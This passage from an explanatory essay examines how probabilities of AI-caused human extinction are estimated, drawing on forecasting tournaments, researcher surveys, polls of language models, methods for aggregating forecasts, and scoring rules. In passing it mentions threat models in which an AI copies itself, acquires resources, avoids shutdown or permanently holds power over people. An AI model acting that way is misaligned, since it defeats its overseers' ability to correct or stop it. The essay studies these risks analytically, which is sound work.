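Critch and Tsimerman put each scenario in the first category that fits, so every killing of all or almost all humans belongs to exactly one category. An attack counts as intentional even if the attacker meant to kill only some people. Critch and Tsimerman gave no probabilities and left out extinction through falling birth rates.

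Because these categories don't overlap, we add their probabilities instead of multiplying them. If each had a 1% chance, the total would be 5%, and someone who had considered only murderous AI would have missed four fifths of it. Long lists can make an estimate too high, just as long chains can make it too low. Someone who gives every imaginable scenario at least 1% will get at least 5% from a list of five and at least 20% from a list of twenty.

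### When the inputs are uncertain

Most forecasters are unsure what probability to give each step, which statisticians call parameter uncertainty. Alex Bates, a health economist, studied its effects in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. He asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities of six steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming that AGI had already been invented. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from AI outside human control, while the average answer was 23.2% when he asked for the overall risk directly.

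Bates then ran a simulation 5,000 times, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% were above 50%. Their geometric mean, a kind of average that gives very small numbers more influence, was about 1.6%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

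The results cluster near zero because a high answer can't make up for a low one. A single answer of 10% limits the product to 10%, and even answers of 100% to the other questions can't raise it further. But a few combinations of high answers keep the ordinary mean up. If the computer picks each answer independently, the expected product equals the product of the mean answers, so the mean over many runs stays close to 18.7%.

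A smaller example makes the difference clear. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. This gives 16 equally likely combinations:

| Steps with a 90% chance | Number of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 66% |
| 3 | 4 | 7% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.09% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |

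The median risk is 0.8%, but the mean is 6.25%, and about two thirds of the mean comes from the one combination in which every step is likely. The risk is therefore probably below 1%, even though the overall chance of catastrophe is 6.25%.

A government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean. If it faced many separate dangers like this one, about 6.25% of them would end in catastrophe, but a budget based on the median would allow for less than 1%. Homeowners use similar reasoning when they insure against fire, even though the median loss from fire is zero.

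The spread of results helps in deciding what to investigate. Bates recommended spending much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, since each would call for a different policy. In the example, learning that one step has a 10% chance would reduce the mean risk from 6.25% to 1.25%, and learning that it has a 90% chance would raise it to 11.25%.

Bates borrowed his method from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no signs of alien civilisations. In their problem, the mean number of civilisations is misleading. If there is a 50% chance of a million civilisations and a 50% chance of none, the mean is half a million, but we should not be surprised to find none. The mean of a set of possible risks does not mislead in this way, because it is the probability that the catastrophe happens.

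Bates also warned that his method fails if the steps are linked. The simulation mixes answers from different people, so it loses any tendency for someone worried about one step to be worried about the others. If the four steps in the example were either all at 10% or all at 90%, the mean risk would be 33%, as it was for the well-run or badly run project. Before trusting any of these averages, we would also have to decide whether it makes sense to pool different people's numbers.

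### When the argument itself may be wrong

All the calculations so far assume that the list of steps is right. Model uncertainty is the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is itself wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include it. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

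Suppose a model puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and that if it is, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the model's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. A more refined version of the same model that gave one in a trillion would make practically no difference unless it was also more reliable.

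Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers need a theory of gravity, a model that includes the right planets and measurements, and correct calculations. The chance that the argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that the calculations are correct.

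Errors of all three kinds are common enough to matter. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

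*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, contains an arithmetic error. It describes a pessimist who gives each of the four escapes a 5% to 25% chance, and it puts the resulting risk at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%, whereas 24% is 0.75⁵. The error hardly affects the paper's argument, but it shows that even a calculation with four factors can contain a published error.

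Physicists have given some of the smallest estimates of extinction risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Nobody can be that sure an argument is right. If the argument had a one in a million chance of containing a flaw, and a flaw meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the risk would be about one in a billion, which is 10^31 times the figure Mangano gave.

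A second argument can lower the estimated risk if it doesn't depend on the first. Suppose two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and either one, if sound, practically rules out a disaster. The chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. If the risk of disaster in that case is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is 1 in 10 million, compared with 1 in 100,000 for one argument alone.

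Model uncertainty changes extreme estimates much more than moderate ones. The strong optimist about AI estimated the risk at 0.01%. If there is a 5% chance that the list of four escapes is badly wrong, and a 10% risk of disaster if it is, the total rises to about 0.5%, or 50 times as much. Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate changes much less. If there is a 20% chance that his premises are the wrong ones, and the risk in that case is between zero and 30%, the total stays between 4% and 10%. Estimates close to 100% should also be lowered to account for model uncertainty. Someone whose argument gives a 99.9% chance of doom, but who allows a 5% chance that the argument is wrong and a 20% risk if it is, should report 96%.

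The same correction applies to forecasts of AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used ten steps to estimate a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. If we allow a 10% chance that those steps badly misrepresent the problem, and a 30% chance of transformative AGI by that date in that case, the estimate rises to 3.4%, although they wrote that even 3% seemed unlikely to them.

The hardest number to choose is the risk of extinction if an argument for safety is wrong. We then have to use a prior, and Freitas-Groff's priors for extinction from AGI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. If we use 1 in 100 and allow a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, that argument alone can't bring our estimate below 1 in 10,000, however low the risk would be if it were right.

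## Asking people for extinction probabilities

A scenario estimate depends on one person's list of steps and the probabilities that person assigns to them. Researchers can also ask many people for the overall probability of extinction and see how much they agree. Since 2022 they have asked superforecasters, AI researchers, the general public and AI systems, and the answers range from zero to near certainty.

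### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They made forecasts, debated them online in teams and could then revise them. The organisers experimented with bonuses for people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

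According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave humanity a 6% chance of going extinct by 2100 from any cause, and a 20% chance of a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills more than a tenth of all people. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
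|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

People within each group disagreed even more. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Yet the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median estimate of total extinction risk was narrow, with an upper end about twice the lower end. That interval estimates how much the median would change if the organisers had recruited a different set of superforecasters. It doesn't measure how unsure each person was or how far the median might be from the truth.

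The institute noted that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart in percentage points on AI and closest on nuclear war. But the experts' median for extinction by nuclear war was 0.55%, about 7 times the superforecasters' 0.074%, and that ratio is nearly the same as the one for AI. People who gave high figures for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others. Much of the gap may therefore come from general beliefs, such as how hard it would be to kill everyone, and less from anything specific to AI.

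Forecasters also disagreed about which dangers were worst. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Ord, in *The Precipice*, thought an engineered pathogen was about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade each other. Some later blamed the format. One said he waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time it came. He described his teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement work on existential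 risk.

### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

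The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

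Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which the organisers took as moderate evidence that the two sides had not simply failed to engage. They also found that the two sides did not expect very different things by 2030. Participants had searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one person from each side, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average.

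Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. If we assume that a catastrophe requires such AI, we can divide each group's risk estimate by its estimate for powerful AI:

- worried group: 20% / 88% = 23%
- sceptics: 0.12% / 90% = 0.13%

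Group medians don't have to multiply exactly, as one person's probabilities should, but these groups nearly agree on one factor and differ about 170-fold on the other. So they disagree almost entirely about what happens after people build AI of this kind.

Rosenberg and colleagues identified four disagreements about that later period: how soon AI would far exceed humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for them, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

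The two sides' forecasts were much closer for a thousand-year period. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. This question covered both a longer period and a broader set of outcomes, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the agreement.

The definition of existential catastrophe also affected the original gap. It covered only extinction or a million-year collapse, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A world where AI permanently held power over billions of living people would not count. When the organisers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%, a ratio of 32, compared with 167 for the main question.

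The remaining disagreement seemed to come from a difference in general outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the worried side may rely on long arguments because it has to explain why the future will differ from the past, whereas the sceptics can point to the record. Another replied that this is no excuse, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Both comments are reasonable, but they don't help us judge how much weight to give the worried group's argument.

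Each side also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds by 2030. People's estimates therefore depend partly on those of others they trust, so a group of forecasters provides fewer independent estimates than it has members.

### Researchers in 2023 and the LEAP panel in 2026

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues covered many more people, who spent much less time on the question. It asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures.

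Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. If others refused for the same reason, the published figures are too high. Worried researchers may also have stayed away, for example because their employers discourage such statements. Only 15% of the researchers invited replied, so the missing answers could change the median a great deal in either direction.

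More recent figures come from the LEAP panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel considered a slow scenario for 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

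| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute said the scenarios differed roughly fivefold. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold.

We can check whether the rows fit together. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the middle row would be an average of the other two, weighted by how likely each was. The 2030 and 2050 figures imply about a 25% chance of rapid progress, and the 2100 figures imply 38%. In their first survey, LEAP's experts gave a rapid scenario a 23% chance. The check is rough because progress could also fall between the two scenarios, but it suggests that the experts considered the conditions seriously rather than just writing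 down a larger number for the more alarming one.

The median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15% if progress was rapid. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI if progress was rapid, and about 30% if it was slow. Some forecasters argued that AI would be involved in nearly every kind of disaster. AI's larger share may therefore partly reflect how people classify an engineered plague or a war in which AI plays some role.

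LEAP did not ask about extinction here. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was about a ninth of their median for catastrophe, and experts' was about a third. If the same ratios applied to AI, LEAP's 5% would imply an extinction risk of 0.6% to 1.5% by 2100. The ratios could easily be different for AI, because an AI that had killed a tenth of humanity might keep killing, whereas a pandemic or a war usually ends.

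In November 2026 another survey of AI researchers found that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). We can't convert that into a probability of extinction, because a researcher could support a slowdown over a 1% risk of extinction or for unrelated reasons.

### What wording and answer format do

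Answers in words are even harder to interpret. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a September 2026 poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Some may have meant 1% and others 40%. A sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

People's estimates depend on the format of the question, too. As part of the 2022 tournament, the organisers also surveyed the public. When they asked for a percentage, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When they asked for odds in the form "1 in so many" and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 1.5 million times lower.

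One explanation is that people use the numbers a format makes convenient. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage, and may write 1 in a million when asked for odds. The test can't confirm this, because the second version changed both the format and the examples. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about which had mattered more. One suggested separating the two effects by showing some people rare events as percentages and others common events as odds.

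An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had views on extinction and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems right, but even an effect a thousand times weaker than the one in the public survey would change an expert's answer by a factor of 1,500. Until somebody runs the test on experts, we won't know how much of their median is due to being asked for a percentage.

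AI Impacts, which runs the researcher survey, argues that its results do not depend much on wording. Across four different questions about extinction or something similar, the median was 5% for three and 10% for the other. The question with the 10% median asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI, while another asked about the same outcomes caused by AI advances in general. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause these outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the survey assigned them at random. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. All four questions also asked for probabilities in much the same form, so their agreement doesn't show how people would answer if asked for odds.

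A public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 produced a more extreme result. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience the general question from the researcher survey, with two changes. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, and had them choose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", instead of writing a number. The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the event, about ten times the researchers' median, and in the 60–80% range afterwards.

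Who attended probably explains most of the difference from the researchers' answers. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was speaking about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The changes to the question would also tend to raise the answers. The added assumption excludes futures in which governments intervene. Six of the seven ranges begin at 5% or higher, so a person with no firm view who picks from near the middle of the list will choose about 50%. The lowest range includes both 4% and one in a billion, so the results can't distinguish between those answers.

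The change during the event is more interesting because the audience and the question stayed the same. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. An hour of discussion changed newcomers' estimates more than eight weeks changed those of the participants in the adversarial collaboration. Polls of people who have seldom thought about extinction may therefore largely reflect what they heard most recently.

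Surveys also use the word "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, where a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, but LEAP's definition required the deaths of about 800 million people. The MIT study also published means, while LEAP published medians. When LEAP asked about an AI event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage by 2050, its experts gave 62% and its superforecasters 70%. In 2022 superforecasters were far less worried than experts about extinction, but in 2026 they thought this smaller disaster slightly more likely than the experts did.

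### Asking AI systems

On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the researcher survey, word for word. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, without web access. At default settings, the models' median answer was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much.

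This close agreement is probably weaker evidence than agreement among people who had studied the question separately, because the models learned from much of the same text. That text includes the results of this survey and many articles quoting P(doom) figures, and the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Developers also train models to give measured answers on controversial subjects, which would discourage extreme estimates such as 0.01% or 90%. Kauk draws the same conclusion about the agreement and warns that AI systems may give people the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist.

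A standard formula shows how little the number of models adds. If n forecasts have equally large errors and each pair of errors has correlation r, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 241/121, or about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1 it is fewer than ten.

Some of the results are harder to explain as an echo. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. The estimates of capable models may reflect information about their own abilities that other models lack, or these models may have absorbed more of the writing by people who worry about AI. Newer models are generally more capable but did not give higher estimates than older ones, which is some evidence against the first explanation. Kauk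 suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published figures out of the training data.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which Tetlock helps to run, publishes the median of forecasts from four leading language models. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and explains its forecast. Like LEAP, AIRO covers catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity.

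The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results, from 10 September. The models put the chance of such a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two are two to three times the figures from LEAP's experts, so the models were not just copying the panel. (The same article describes Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, so even professional forecasters mix up extinction with broader disasters.)

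With only four models, the median depends heavily on which ones are included. For 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. If one of them had also been 1.5%, the median would have been at most 4.5%. AIRO always uses the top-scoring eligible models on an index of AI capability, so its forecast can change when a company releases a new model, even if nobody has learned anything new about the danger. Harford's October column gave the 2050 figure as less than 5%, so the forecast may already have changed.

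The reason to listen to these models is their record on ordinary questions. In July 2026, one of them matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how the forecasters' performance declines on other kinds. Whether humanity will go extinct by 2100 is about as far from a traditional question as possible, for both models and superforecasters.

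### Combining the answers

Anyone who wants a single number from these people has to choose how to combine their forecasts. The choice matters little when forecasters roughly agree. Four members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) put the chance of a third world war at 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%. The group reported the geometric mean, 15%, while the ordinary mean is 18% and the median is 11%.

For extinction, the method can matter more than the evidence. Suppose five people put the risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is their sum divided by five, or 12.2%. The median is the middle forecast, 1%. A third method is the geometric mean of odds. We convert each forecast to odds, multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back to a probability:

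(1/9,999 × 1/999 × 1/99 × 1/9 × 1/1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0102, or a probability of about 1%

The methods also react differently when one person changes their mind:

| Method | Original forecasts | Lowest changes to one in a billion | Highest changes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.2% | 12.2% | 21.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

The mean depends mostly on the most worried person, whose 50% accounts for more than four fifths of it. The geometric mean of odds can depend just as heavily on the most confident sceptic. If one person answers exactly zero, it falls to zero whatever the others answer, and some participants in the 2022 tournament did answer zero. Extreme answers at either end have little effect on the median, but it leaves out real information, because it would still be 1% if the two most worried people both answered 99%.

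The argument for the mean is the same as it was for uncertain inputs. If we think one of the five people is right, and each is equally likely to be, then our own probability of extinction has to be the mean of theirs. Using the mean also keeps totals consistent. Suppose one person gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction and a pandemic 0.1%, and another gives the same figures the other way round. Both put the total at 10.1%. The means are 5.05% for each cause, which also add up to 10.1%. The geometric means of the odds give about 1% for each cause, or about 2% in total.

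The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether we combine people's forecasts before or after they update on new evidence. Suppose all five people learn something that is ten times as likely if humanity is heading for extinction as if it isn't. Bayes' theorem multiplies everyone's odds by ten, which also multiplies the geometric mean by ten, so the combined forecast rises to 9.3% in either order. The median also gives the same answer in either order, but the mean doesn't. If we average first and then update, 12.2% becomes 58%, but if the five people update first, their new forecasts average 31%.

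This apparent fault in the mean comes from keeping the weights equal after the news. If exactly one of the five people is right, evidence of approaching extinction also makes it more likely that a worried person is the one who is right. The worried people should then get more weight, and with the correct weights the average is 58% in both cases.

So the choice depends on why people disagree. If each forecaster has a different piece of evidence, multiplying odds is closer to how Bayes' theorem would combine them. If they have seen the same evidence but believe incompatible things about how the world works, the mean is more suitable. The adversarial collaboration looks like the second case, because both sides could explain each other's arguments and still disagreed. But most published figures, including those from the tournament, LEAP and AIRO, are medians. A prevention budget based on them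 would probably be too small, unless there is a reason to dismiss the highest forecasts.

The mean's weakness is that it depends on how many people from each side take part. Averaging the two medians from the adversarial collaboration gives 10%, but only because the organisers recruited 11 people from each side. With nine sceptics for every worried participant, the weighted average of the same two medians would be 2.1%. No survey can determine the right proportion, since that would require knowing how much to trust each side about extinction.

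## Whether extinction forecasts are guesswork

Critics say that extinction forecasters have neither a method nor a track record, which are what people usually look at when deciding how far to trust a forecaster. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, wrote that none of the high estimates of extinction risk came from a rigorous method suited to the task. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They found that 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

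Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the most careful version of the charge that extinction forecasts are guesswork in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that people can give a unique event a probability and don't mind researchers or companies doing so, but they object to governments relying on the figures. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and they think nobody can justify the existing figures to a sceptic.

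### Three ways to justify a probability

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, deduction or appeal to personal judgment. An insurer uses induction to estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers. Choosing the records takes some judgment, but different choices might change the estimate by only about 20%. Geopolitical forecasters have more difficulty choosing comparable cases. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, they could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

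Narayanan and Kapoor place extinction by AI much further along the same scale. They argue that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about the two main uncertainties: whether people can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it. The wide range of Freitas-Groff's priors also suggests that such comparisons settle little. But AI progress since 2024 has provided a lot of evidence about whether people can build superintelligent AI. Even in 2023, the worried and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration nearly agreed that very powerful AI was coming this century. The lack of a reference class is now mainly a problem for estimating what happens after such AI is built.

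Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate deduction with a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel, and only the jewel's location is unknown. Asteroid forecasters come close to this because they have well-tested physics. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and politics.

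Carlsmith partly answers the charge of guesswork by dividing his forecast into six premises and multiplying their probabilities. The multiplication is valid, but each of the six probabilities is still a judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a careful forecaster must also allow for the chance that the model is wrong, and that no model can supply that probability. The same is true of risk estimates for asteroids and particle colliders. The asteroid estimate is better because the theory behind it has made so many successful predictions that doubts about it hardly change the answer.

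That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think it only lets forecasters skip the explanation. When they read the reasons participants gave in the 2022 tournament, they found ordinary speculation. One idea was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. Another was that AI might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

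Many geopolitical forecasts also come from loose comparisons and intuition. Narayanan and Kapoor accept those because researchers have scored the forecasters on many questions and found that some do consistently well. A judgment without a stated method can therefore earn trust if the forecaster has a good record. It is unclear whether anybody could have such a record for extinction.

### Why nobody can show skill at forecasting extinction

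If a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody is left to score it. Someone who says every year that the risk is zero will have a perfect record for as long as anyone can check, whether the true risk is one in a billion or one in ten.

Betting doesn't solve this. Beard and colleagues point out that the forecasting site Metaculus has a question on human extinction but can't reward people who correctly predict it, so it asks users to answer in good faith. They mention a proposal to trade something people would want in a catastrophe, such as access to a survival shelter. That might work for disasters with survivors, but not for extinction.

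Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's good record on other subjects is little evidence that they can predict extinction by AI. They ask us to imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We wouldn't believe the prediction, despite the record.

The 2022 tournament provides a partial test of this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compared participants' estimates of long-term risk with their accuracy on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been settled. The correlations were all close to zero, though with so few questions a weak link could have gone unnoticed. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so neither group's record is yet a reason to trust its extinction estimate over the other's. The experts did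 better on four measures of AI progress, giving what happened an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

### How scoring rules treat small risks

Even a long record would reveal little about how well someone judges very small probabilities. Forecasters are usually graded with one of two scoring rules:

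- The logarithmic rule takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores −0.22, and a perfect forecast scores 0.
- The Brier rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The same 80% forecast scores 0.04, and lower is better.

If the true chance of a disaster is one in a million and a forecaster says 1%, her forecast is ten thousand times too high. The error adds, on average, about 0.01 to her penalty under the logarithmic rule and 0.0001 under the Brier rule. Saying 70% when the true chance is 60% adds more, 0.023 and 0.01 respectively. A forecaster who is slightly better at everyday questions can therefore get the best overall score while hugely exaggerating every small risk.

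Narayanan and Kapoor estimated how many forecasts it would take to expose this fault. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters always know them. F reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G says 1% even when the truth is 0.2%. F is the better forecaster, and the fault counts as exposed once each has made enough forecasts for F to be 95% likely to have the better score.

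Their forecasts follow the same rule except when the true probability is below 1%, which is the case for only one question in a hundred. Even then, G loses very little. If ε is G's minimum of 0.01, G's average disadvantage per forecast is about

- ε²/4, or 0.000025, under the logarithmic rule
- ε³/3, or 0.00000033, under the Brier rule

Luck has a much larger effect. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the scores at about 0.1, so the random error in an average of N scores is roughly √(0.1/N). Exposing G requires this error to be smaller than G's disadvantage, which takes more than 160 million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and more than 900 billion under the Brier rule. These numbers are close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own figures of about a hundred million and a trillion.

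These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, chance would affect their scores equally on 99% of them, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Looking only at G's 1% forecasts would be quicker than using the overall score. If a forecaster gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because that result would have only a 5% chance if they were accurate.

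So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the exaggeration of small risks "simply empirically undetectable". But the test requires many unrelated questions about rare events, about 3,000 for forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 3 million for forecasts of one in a million. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests letting forecasters practise on simulated worlds, which could supply as many rare events as necessary. Even then, we would learn only whether someone exaggerates small risks in general. Extinction by AI is a single question, and a person could be wrong about it even if they forecast other rare events well.

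The logarithmic rule penalizes the opposite mistake much more heavily. If someone gives an event zero probability and it happens, the penalty is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that unsure forecasters have an incentive to report the high end of their range. Their footnote gives the more exact result that the rule rewards reporting the mean. The mean is also the correct probability for someone unsure which of several values is right, so this incentive does not make honest forecasts too high.

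### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Researchers can score forecasters without waiting for the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with strong records into two independent groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median. Each forecaster's best strategy is then to work hard and answer honestly, if they all expect the others to do so.

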